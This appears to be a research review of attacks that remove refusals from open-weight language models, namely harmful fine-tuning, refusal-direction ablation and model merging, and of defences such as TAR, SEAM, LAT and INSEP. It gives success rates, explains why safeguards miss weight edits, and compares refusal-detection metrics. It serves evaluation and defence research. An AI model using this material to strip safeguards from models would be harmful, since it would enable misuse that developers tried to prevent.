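Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 with all weights trained and 0.81 with LoRA. The other harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Even training on harmless text made models more harmful. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Smaller experiments with harmful LoRA fine-tuning gave 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

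The limit on lost ability was important because, without it, searching for the highest StrongREJECT score cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state is unlikely to help anyone do harm. A low StrongREJECT score can also mislead. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model scored 0.76 on average and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were worse.

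TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five safeguarded versions. But before any attack, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it was a real loss of capability, since the score rose only to 0.24 when Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the answers.

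The 10% limit doesn't account for this loss, because it is relative to the model's ability after the developer adds the safeguard. An attack on TAR met the limit if the model's MMLU-Pro score stayed above roughly 0.16. A fair comparison of safeguards should therefore include how much ability each one removes, as well as its score under attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards themselves to each of three models, with similar results. With most of the safeguards, average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning was close to that of an unprotected model. Two safeguards greatly damaged the Llama models' general ability without making them durable. For one of these two, ordinary training on the same data did similar damage, so the method itself may not be the cause.

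The safeguards did better against a weaker attacker, who was limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Once tuned for this threat, a safeguard called Booster lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was still ineffective against the full-strength attack.

Results can also change between versions of a benchmark. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as often the most robust safeguard. In the later paper, what appears to be the same method, now called CRL, averages 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the unprotected model.

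The nine attacks include neither refusal-direction ablation nor merging. The paper mentions ablation as a kind of tampering and says that TamperBench implements it, but reports no results for it and doesn't describe it in the appendix on attack methods. One of the five safeguarded Llama models, ReFAT, was trained specifically against simulated refusal ablation, so the results don't show how well it resists the attack it was designed for. Anyone can add attacks to the toolkit, and the paper refers readers to its code repository for the current list, which may have grown.

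### A developer's own worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to study how dangerous the model would be without its refusals, rather than how hard they were to remove. In that work, Wallace and colleagues assumed that someone would remove them.

They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of advanced science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges.

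Testing a maliciously fine-tuned model could give very different results from testing the released one. On one set of written biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it did better than human experts. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Overall, the fine-tuned model performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be under its high-risk threshold in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to them.

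Leaving out ablation and merging matters less in OpenAI's test than in a durability test. Once fine-tuning has brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities, refusal-direction ablation has few refusals left to remove. It could still make the same result much cheaper to reach, but OpenAI was asking how bad the result could be if the attacker already had a large budget.

### Gradients, steps and data

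These tests differ in scale but cover much the same kind of attacker, one who uses gradients. TAR trains against simulated gradient descent, SEAM penalises attackers who follow the gradient of a harmful loss, and all nine attacks in TamperBench, including the embedding attack, use gradient optimisation. Projecting out a direction or averaging two models involves no gradient optimisation.

Tests usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of training steps, so a safeguard that survives 500 steps counts as more durable than one that survives 50. Projection and merging aren't measured in training steps, so a developer can't use the step count to estimate how much of either a safeguard would withstand.

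In these tests, the attacker also has examples of harmful answers. Both TAR and SEAM use such examples to build the safeguard, and SEAM's developers took theirs from the same collection they used for most of their test attacks. An attacker who removes the refusal direction or merges models doesn't need examples of harmful answers.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of durability because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. Qi and colleagues accept narrow tests, comparing them to a safe rating that certifies resistance to an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time. Most durability results include the number of fine-tuning steps, but readers can easily miss that fine-tuning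 was almost the only attack tested.

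## Why can a safeguard resist fine-tuning and fail against a weight edit?

TAR and SEAM both make harmful fine-tuning harder, but there is no reason in how they work to expect them to protect against a projection. Kuo and colleagues found that ablation gets past both, although less consistently than their headline figures suggest. How much this matters depends on whether fine-tuning is so much stronger than other attacks that testing against it is enough.

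### What a gradient-based defence constrains

SEAM sets the harmful-data gradient $g_a$ against the harmless-data gradient $g_b$, so that a fine-tuning step of $-\eta\,g_a$ raises the harmless loss. But an attacker can change the weights in other ways, and any small change $\Delta$ alters the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx g_a \cdot \Delta, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx g_b \cdot \Delta$$

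Other choices of $\Delta$ need not raise the harmless loss. In the earlier example, where $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, a change in the direction $(-0.8, -0.6)$ lowers the harmful loss and leaves the harmless loss unchanged.

A projection is one of these other choices, because it changes each matrix $W$ by $-r(r^\top W)$, which depends on the refusal direction and the current weights but not on $g_a$. The edit might still damage the model by chance, but nothing in SEAM's training makes that likely. TAR's training doesn't account for projections either, because its loss measures harm only after simulated fine-tuning.

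Other safeguards make the loss surface ill-conditioned, so that a step size that suits some weights is far too large for others. Rosati and colleagues point out that rewriting a model's parameters can change how gradient descent behaves without changing what the model computes. Suppose a model outputs the product $ab$, and an attacker wants to lower it from 1. With $a = b = 1$, one gradient step of size 0.1 takes the output to 0.81. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the output also starts at 1, but the same step takes it to about $-9$. The second version would look resistant to anyone who tried only that step size.

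Ablation isn't sensitive to this kind of rewriting. Multiply an output matrix $W$ by a constant $c$, and shrink the vector $u$ that it reads by the same factor. The edited matrix then writes

$$(I - rr^\top)(cW)\left(\frac{u}{c}\right) = (I - rr^\top)\,Wu$$

which is what it would have written before the rewriting. The refusal direction is the same too, because the residual stream hasn't changed. A safeguard that worked only by rescaling weights could therefore disrupt fine-tuning badly and have no effect at all on ablation.

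Real safeguards also change what the model computes, so this argument doesn't prove that they fail against a weight edit. Training a model to resist fine-tuning might happen to spread refusal over several directions, or leave the model less able to answer harmful requests once it stops refusing. Only testing a safeguard against weight edits can show whether it resists them.

### An edit has no training steps to slow down

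A projection goes straight to the edited weights, so a safeguard that works by adding training steps has no path to lengthen.

Those weights are also close by. The size of the change to a matrix, relative to the matrix itself, is

$$\frac{\lVert rr^\top W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert r^\top W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

If $W$ wrote equally in all directions of a stream with 4,096 dimensions, this ratio would be $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 1.6%. Real matrices don't write equally in all directions, so this figure only gives a sense of scale. Fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights, and Kuo and colleagues call it the most expressive class of attack. But a safeguard can make a compliant version of the model hard for gradient descent to reach, even when that version is only a small weight change away.

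The same reasoning applies to merging, except that merging also needs an uncensored relative of the safeguarded model. If the developer has released only the safeguarded version, someone must first produce that relative, perhaps by the kind of fine-tuning that the safeguard resists.

### Only the refusal has to go

Neither of these points would help an attacker if the model didn't know the answers. Refusal training usually leaves that knowledge in place, and Kuo and colleagues argue that SEAM and TAR also leave it in place.

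Even methods that try to remove knowledge often leave it recoverable. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight such methods to Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting models on questions about hazardous biology. A single training step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight. One step on harmless material can't have taught the models that much hazardous biology, so they must have retained most of the knowledge.

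Ablation wouldn't necessarily recover knowledge hidden in this way, because those models weren't refusing to answer. The argument about edits is strongest for safeguards that train a model to refuse. Kuo and colleagues tested versions of TAR and SEAM that do this.

### What ablation did to SEAM and TAR

The main experiment used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the ordinary chat model, one with SEAM and one with TAR. Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves. To keep the comparison consistent, they used the dataset from TAR's original refusal experiments for both, so they didn't test SEAM exactly as its developers built it.

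They took harmful requests from three test sets and used a language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test set | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
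| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM made the model refuse more before the attack but gave it little protection against ablation, which succeeded on 96% of AdvBench requests with SEAM and 97% without it. TAR protected the model much better, though ablation still raised the success rate on AdvBench from 4% to 62%.

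The ablated SEAM model also kept its abilities, even though SEAM's protection depends on harmful changes ruining the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single edit.

The results varied between model families. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation succeeded on 80% of BeaverTails requests with SEAM and 76% with TAR, so TAR's advantage nearly disappeared. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, ablation alone succeeded 16% of the time, prefilling alone 34%, and the two together 63%, so a test that used only ablation would have missed most of the model's vulnerability.

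### One edit or the best of 96

The ablation figures for the 8B model don't describe any one edited model. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edits, each to a single layer, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 edited models answered it. If each edit worked on a given request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ edits worked would be

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

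If each edit independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.04$, the chance that at least one of $N = 96$ edits succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^N$, or 98%. The actual gain is smaller because some requests are harder than others, so real edits aren't independent. On BeaverTails, one randomly chosen edit succeeded against SEAM 4% of the time, and the best of 96 succeeded 73% of the time.

Kuo and colleagues also report results for smaller budgets, including results for edits they selected by how well the edits worked on separate requests. The table lists these results with the rates before any attack, in percent.

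| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | One random edit | One pre-selected edit | Best of ten pre-selected | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 4 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 4 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 30 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 5 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 77 |

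The conclusion still holds for SEAM. With one pre-selected edit, the model answered 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. It answered only 8% of HarmBench requests, but this seems to reflect a poor first choice of edit, since it answered 90% with the best of five pre-selected edits.

TAR looks far less fragile against one pre-selected edit than it does in the 96-edit results. The single edit raised the rate on BeaverTails only from 5% to 6%. TAR still isn't immune, because the same edit raised the rate from 4% to 30% on AdvBench and from 29% to 40% on HarmBench.

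The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone with one request can try many edits and keep the best reply, provided they can recognise a good one. That is harder for a request such as a laboratory protocol, where a wrong answer may look convincing. Someone who publishes an edited model must choose one set of weights, so the single-edit figure is the better guide.

The comparison with the unedited model is also uneven, because that model had one attempt at each request and the edited versions had 96 in total. On HarmBench, a random edit barely changed TAR's success rate (29% to 30%), but the best of 20 random edits reached 66%. Part of that rise may come from asking again with slightly different models. Testing repeated attempts on lightly perturbed models, without using a refusal direction, would show how large that part is.

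Repeated attempts can also inflate the success rate by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labelled 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, 96 attempts would produce at least one false success on 62% of requests. A judge's errors on similar replies are probably strongly correlated, so the true inflation should be smaller. Best-of-$N$ results still need a more accurate judge than single-attempt results do.

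The experiment may understate the attack's strength because each edit changed only one layer, so other layers could still write the refusal direction to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues projected that direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Kuo and colleagues' results don't show how well TAR would resist that fuller edit.

### Where the published figures disagree

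The two tables give different results for what seems to be the same attack on TAR. On AdvBench, the best of 96 edits succeeded on 62% of requests in the main results and 68% in the budget experiment. On HarmBench the figures are 33% and 77%. The SEAM figures match throughout, as do TAR's on BeaverTails.

The HarmBench rate was 29% with no attack, so 33% after ablation would mean that ablation hardly worked, while 77% would mean that it more than doubled the rate. The higher figure fits the rest of the budget experiment better, since the best of 20 random edits had already reached 66%. But Kuo and colleagues don't explain why the two figures differ, and neither is a sound basis for a claim about TAR.

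The experimental set-up can change these rates substantially. In a separate, later experiment, ablation succeeded on 67.0% of BeaverTails requests even with TAR combined with ART, a defence against ablation. The main results give a much lower rate of 26% for TAR alone, but the rates from the two experiments aren't comparable because the later one used another judge and a different selection of requests.

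### Is TAR robust or damaged?

TAR's lower rates come with a large loss of ability. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the ordinary model scored 68.0%, SEAM 63.0% and TAR 47.4%, so TAR lost nearly half of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. TAR scored 48.4% after one pre-selected ablation edit, so the edit didn't restore the lost ability or cause any further loss.

However, the edit lowered TAR's score from 28.9 to 21.6 on a test that compares replies to ordinary instructions with reference answers, while it raised the other two models' scores. An ablated TAR model may fail to produce some harmful answers because it writes worse answers in general. The judge only labels answers as harmful or not, so its labels can't be used to tell these failures from refusals that survived the edit.

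Kuo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model can still refuse after ablation if it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they plotted each model's internal states after ablation, TAR kept the two kinds of request further apart than SEAM or the ordinary model did. The plots fit this explanation, but in a related experiment on an unprotected model, some harmful requests moved towards the harmless group and the model still refused them.

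A fair test would compare TAR with an unprotected model of similar ability. Without that comparison, TAR's results show only that a model with this safeguard was harder to ablate, and that the safeguard came with a trade-off few developers would accept.

### Does a fine-tuning test cover the other attacks?

One could still argue that ablation tests are unnecessary. Fine-tuning can change any weight in any direction, and it breaks most safeguards when attackers choose the training settings well. If it is always the stronger attack, fine-tuning tests already show the worst case.

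*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* offers some support. On 64 of its 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of five attacks through the prompt. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as an unpublished attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

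But these results compare fine-tuning with prompts, not with weight edits. The study's six tampering attacks were three kinds of fine-tuning, two kinds of optimised change to the model's internal vectors, and pruning. They didn't include refusal-direction ablation.

The study's finding about correlated robustness is also easy to overread. Three components explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. In simplified form, the success of attack $j$ on model $i$ is

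$$s_{ij} \approx m_j + u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2} + u_{i3}v_{j3}$$

where $m_j$ is the attack's average success, the $v$ terms describe the attack and the $u$ terms describe the model. A fine-tuning result gives one equation for three unknown $u$ values. Two models with the same fine-tuning score can therefore differ a lot under another attack, even if the three components explain everything.

The largest component separated harmful fine-tuning from all the other attacks. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while tampering attacks generally correlated less, both with one another and with prompt attacks. Pruning, the only weight edit in the study that needed no training, behaved more like prompt attacks that don't use gradients than like harmful fine-tuning.

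Ablation may belong in that group too. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, cites evidence that many jailbreak prompts suppress the same refusal signal in the residual stream that ablation removes. If so, a model's resistance to jailbreaks could predict its resistance to ablation better than its resistance to fine-tuning does. None of these studies tests that prediction directly.

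The 89% also comes from models that had supposedly lost knowledge. For refusals, the study had only nine models, all based on Llama 3 8B. Three components explained 96% of the variation among them, but a high figure was easier to reach because nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways around their average. These models gave no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

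*Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that attacks without gradients break TAR and SEAM, but also that benchmark-scale tests find fine-tuning attacks to be dominant. TamperBench's published results, at least, can't show that fine-tuning beats ablation, because they don't include ablation.

### The same models under both attacks

In the most direct comparison, Brugere and colleagues applied seven defences to Llama 3.2 1B and attacked each version separately with 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning and with whichever ablation attack worked best. INSEP, ART, AMRA and ReFAT are designed to withstand ablation, while representation rerouting (RR), latent adversarial training (LAT) and Booster are broader defences. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over three runs, where lower is safer.

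| Version | Fine-tuning | Worst ablation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| RR | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four of the seven scored slightly worse. Under ablation, the scores differed by up to 0.83.

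That range runs from LAT to the undefended model, but the spread among the defences alone is 0.70. LAT's score of 0.004 comes from a model that refused every request, including harmless ones. Without LAT, the other six defences still ranged from 0.049 to 0.701, a spread about ten times as wide as under fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning did more harm than ablation to each of the seven defended models, so adding ablation to the tests wouldn't have changed their worst-case scores. On this evidence, the objection is correct for those models. It is wrong for the undefended model, where ablation scored 0.832 and fine-tuning 0.727. Fine-tuning with better settings might have closed that gap, but a tester who ran only this 100-step attack would have underestimated the worst case.

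### A failed test and a passed one

These results appear to conflict with those for SEAM, which its developers reported as surviving their main fine-tuning attacks but which ablation broke easily. The two cases differ in how the fine-tuning test turned out. If fine-tuning makes a model fully harmful, ablation can add little to the serious worst case the tester has already found. But if fine-tuning fails, the tester knows only that those particular runs failed.

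If the most harmful fine-tuning run scores 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, weight edits can raise the worst case by at most 0.2, compared with 0.9 if that run scores 0.1. Developers are most likely to skip further tests after a low fine-tuning score, which is when those tests could change the result most.

Stronger fine-tuning attacks than the original ones might have exposed SEAM without any ablation. *Fool's Gold* cites work in which fine-tuning that adapts to the defence while preserving the model's abilities defeats the whole class of safeguards SEAM belongs to. But the tester would have to find the right attack first, which can take many trials. Ablation is a simple, separate check on whether that search was good enough.

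It can't replace that search either. Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning and ablation on five safeguards, including TAR, SEAM and Booster. Their fine-tuning attack was mild, with only a tenth of the training examples harmful. All five safeguards reduced its success, TAR by the most, at 26 percentage points, but all remained vulnerable to ablation. The stronger fine-tuning attack that Brugere and colleagues ran was enough to expose every defence without ablation.

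### Choosing between defences

The fine-tuning column alone gives a developer almost no basis for choosing a defence. Its seven scores lie between 0.705 and 0.790, close to the undefended model's score. The attack had overwhelmed every defence by 100 steps, so the test couldn't show whether one had lasted longer than another. Scores after 10 or 20 steps might have shown a difference.

The ablation column does separate the defences, but in a different order. LAT had the worst score under fine-tuning and the lowest under ablation. Across the seven defences, the rank correlation between the two columns is about $-0.3$. With so few defences and such small differences in one column, this correlation is not evidence of a real trade-off, but it also doesn't support using one ranking in place of the other.

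Results can also differ between ablation methods. Averaged over eight models, LAT scored 0.043 against the affine edit, which restores the average harmless component, and 0.506 against an automated tool that searches over many edits. Brugere and colleagues therefore report both average harm, which reflects how many attacks a defence covers, and maximum harm, which measures what an attacker achieves by choosing the most effective attack.

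### Likely attackers and determined ones

Fine-tuning takes relatively little computation. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took 1 to 16 forward and backward passes each, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The attacks that optimised internal vectors took 600 forward and backward passes, and one prompt attack took thousands of forward passes.

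Ablation needs no backward passes, but searching over many edits can still take a long time. Brugere and colleagues found that the automated tool took between 4 and 21 times as long as a plain ablation. Ablation and fine-tuning therefore differ less in computation than one might expect from the term "training-free". Ablation's more important advantage is probably that it takes less skill and preparation. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try gradient-free methods first because they are more efficient.

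If so, a defence against ablation could reduce harm even when fine-tuning still defeats it. Let $q$ be the share of attackers who ablate, and suppose that the rest fine-tune. The average harm is then

$$q\,H_{\text{ablation}} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

With an invented value of $q = 0.9$, the scores for Llama 3.2 1B work out to 0.82 for the undefended model and 0.20 for INSEP. INSEP's worst case is 0.717, barely better than the undefended model's fine-tuning score. A developer could reasonably call INSEP very useful or nearly useless, depending on which figure mattered to them.

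The average holds only if every attacker works alone, but once one person publishes a fine-tune, everyone else can use it. As copies spread, the average moves towards the worst case. A defence against the easy attack may delay such a release or reduce the number of people able to make one, but it can't prevent it.

### Resisting edits doesn't imply resisting fine-tuning

A safeguard can also resist ablation but not fine-tuning. INSEP lowered the worst ablation score from 0.832 to 0.146 but left the fine-tuning score almost unchanged, at 0.717 compared with 0.727. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, ART reduced the success rate of ablation by 34 percentage points but didn't reduce that of fine-tuning.

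A defence against ablation can make the refusal direction hard to estimate, or train the model to refuse without it. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on that direction. It trains the model to give compliant replies by adjusting whatever weights produce them, so it can weaken refusal wherever the defence has put it.

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main evaluation because it didn't distinguish between defences, and they caution that a model that resists their attacks may still fail against someone who fine-tunes it. Their reason is sound for ranking defences against ablation, but for a developer deciding whether to release a model, the more important result is probably that fine-tuning defeated all seven defences.

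## How is the refusal left after an edit measured?

An edit rarely removes every refusal, and counting the rest by hand would mean reading thousands of replies. Most testers instead use software that searches each reply for common refusal phrases, or a second language model that judges whether the reply is a refusal. Automated editing tools also track KL divergence, which measures how much the edited model's output probabilities differ from the original's, as a rough guide to how much the edit has damaged the model. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions, including whether newer models seem harder to edit than older ones.

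### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest detectors, such as the refusal score that Arditi and colleagues used, look for stock refusal phrases. The automated tool that Young used searches the first 100 tokens of each reply for any of 33 markers. This check takes almost no time, so the tool can repeat it for every edit it tries.

Phrase matching makes mistakes in both directions. It counts a refusal when a model writes "I cannot condone this" and then gives full instructions, and it counts compliance when a model changes the subject or writes nonsense. A weight edit could make either mistake more common, since it may suppress the usual opening of a refusal without making the rest of the reply useful.

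### Asking another model

A judge model reads the request and the reply, then returns a label. The judge can be a general-purpose model given written instructions or a small model trained for the task. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, separately labels whether a reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful.

Young found that, of the edited models' replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier rated only 75.1% as harmful. A fall in refusals therefore probably overstates the rise in harmful help, which is one reason some researchers prefer a composite measure such as the StrongREJECT score.

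### How often do detectors agree with people?

Young cites agreement figures from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests refusals on 440 unsafe requests covering 44 topics. For each request, Xie, Qi and colleagues collected 16 replies from different models, half to the plain request and half to altered versions, such as translations, ciphers and appeals to authority. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 replies as refusals or as "fulfilment", meaning real help with the request. The team used 2,640 of these to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

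They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of replies on which the detector and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often the detector and the people use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because 69.6% of the replies were refusals, so a detector that called every reply a refusal would agree with the people about 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

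| Detector | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.81 |

If a detector used the two labels in the same proportions as the human labelers, chance agreement would be $0.696^2 + 0.304^2 = 0.577$. A kappa of 0.37 would then mean raw agreement of about 73%, barely above the 70% a detector would get by calling every response a refusal. WildGuard's kappa would correspond to about 83%, and that of the fine-tuned judges to about 92%.

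The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on the same people's labels for other replies to the same 440 requests. The labelling rules also made phrase matching look worse. Xie and colleagues counted any reply without real help as a refusal, including the nonsense that some models wrote in response to a cipher. Phrase matching usually misses such replies because they rarely contain phrases like "I'm sorry".

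Phrase matching's score depends on the replies it is tested on, and it did much better than 0.37 on another set. Joad and colleagues tested detectors on replies to XSTest, a set of prompts for studying over-refusal, and found a kappa of 0.80 for phrase matching and 0.93 for WildGuard. But they calculated these figures only on replies where their three human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases.

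Kappa can also be low when two raters rarely disagree. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed 85.2% of the time on whether a reply was coherent, but kappa was only 0.24. Nearly every reply was coherent, so the raters would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Kappa can be low for the same reason when a heavily edited model almost never refuses, so a study of such models should also report raw agreement.

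### First-token KL divergence

To avoid choosing an edit that ruins the model, an editing tool also measures how much each edit changes the model's response to harmless prompts. Let $p(v \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of starting its reply to prompt $x$ with token $v$, and let $p'(v \mid x)$ be the edited model's. The first-token KL divergence over a set $B$ of harmless prompts is

$$D = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\sum_v p(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid x)}{p'(v \mid x)}$$

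The divergence is zero if the original and edited models' probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model always starts with one of two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the edit changes these to 0.72 and 0.28, the divergence is about 0.098, just under the cap of 0.1 that Young used.

First-token KL is fast to compute because the model processes each prompt only once, but it can miss a model that starts a reply normally and goes wrong later. Across 56 edited models, Young found almost no correlation ($-0.03$) between first-token KL and the average change on five tests of ability. A search had selected these models to stay under the cap, so their KL values fell in a narrow range, which may have hidden some of the relationship.

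A slower measure worked better on the same models. It takes the original model's full replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculates how much less probable they are under the edited model, averaged over every token. Models that diverged more tended to lose more ability, with a correlation of $-0.48$.

### Comparing older and newer releases

The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which solves a separate optimisation problem for each weight matrix, reported that edits using a refusal direction increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models. Four pairs, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, consisted of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was a smaller Qwen pair.

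The direction-based methods were difference in means, a version called MPOA that is meant to disturb harmless behaviour less, and one called SOM that removes several directions. Young also used a fourth on the small pair. For each model and method, the tool tried 100 versions of the edit. It scored each by counting refusal phrases in replies to 100 harmful prompts and measuring first-token KL on 100 harmless ones. Young then chose the version with the fewest refusals among those with a KL of at most 0.1.

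The main test used 972 other harmful prompts, though 44 closely matched prompts in the dataset used for the search. Four public test sets supplied 772, and the other 200 came from a bank of requests for malicious code that Young had helped compile. WildGuard labelled the replies. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, with results for the direction-based methods averaged.

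| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not always harder to edit. The OLMo pair fits the ARA developer's claim best. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, but direction-based edits left far more refusals on the newer one and ARA did not. In the large Qwen pair, however, ARA left 34.4 points more refusal on the newer model.

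A newer model may also refuse more after an edit because it refused more before it. Mistral-Small-3.2 refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor before editing and slightly less afterwards, so the edits removed more refusals from the newer model. In the large Qwen pair, the gap in refusals between the two models was slightly smaller after direction-based edits than before.

The newer model in each pair differs from the older one in architecture and training as well as safety measures, and in the small pair it has only about half as many parameters. The comparison can therefore show that a particular release was harder to edit, but not that better safety training was the reason.

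### The method can reverse the answer

The averages hide large differences between methods. This table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of the four larger new models refused.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
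| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

On Gemma 4, difference in means had no effect, but ARA removed nearly all the refusals. A tester who tried only difference in means might have called the model robust. On Qwen3.8, however, MPOA left far fewer refusals than ARA did.

ARA makes a higher-rank change than the direction-based methods and also searches for that change differently. Either difference could explain its success on Gemma 4, so the result doesn't prove that the model spreads refusal over many directions.

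Architecture explains some of the differences. In some models, including the Gemma and OLMo models, output normalisation lets part of an ablated direction back into the residual stream. When Young corrected MPOA for this, refusals fell by 19.9 points on Gemma 4 but only 4.2 on Gemma 2. The correction also badly damaged Gemma 4's abilities. After the correction, the newer OLMo model still refused 57.0 points more than the older one, down from 61.4.

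### The prompts can reverse it too

For Gemma, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal on the newer model for the malicious-code prompts, but 6.8 points less for the public test sets. Weighting these by the number of prompts gives the overall figure:

$$\frac{200 \times 49.3 + 772 \times (-6.8)}{972} \approx 4.7$$

A different mix of prompts could have produced a negative number. OLMo showed an increase on both sources, 45.2 points on the public sets and 4.8 on the code prompts. Developers may also have trained newer models on the public prompts, which would make those models look harder to edit than they would on unfamiliar requests.

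### A larger budget removes more

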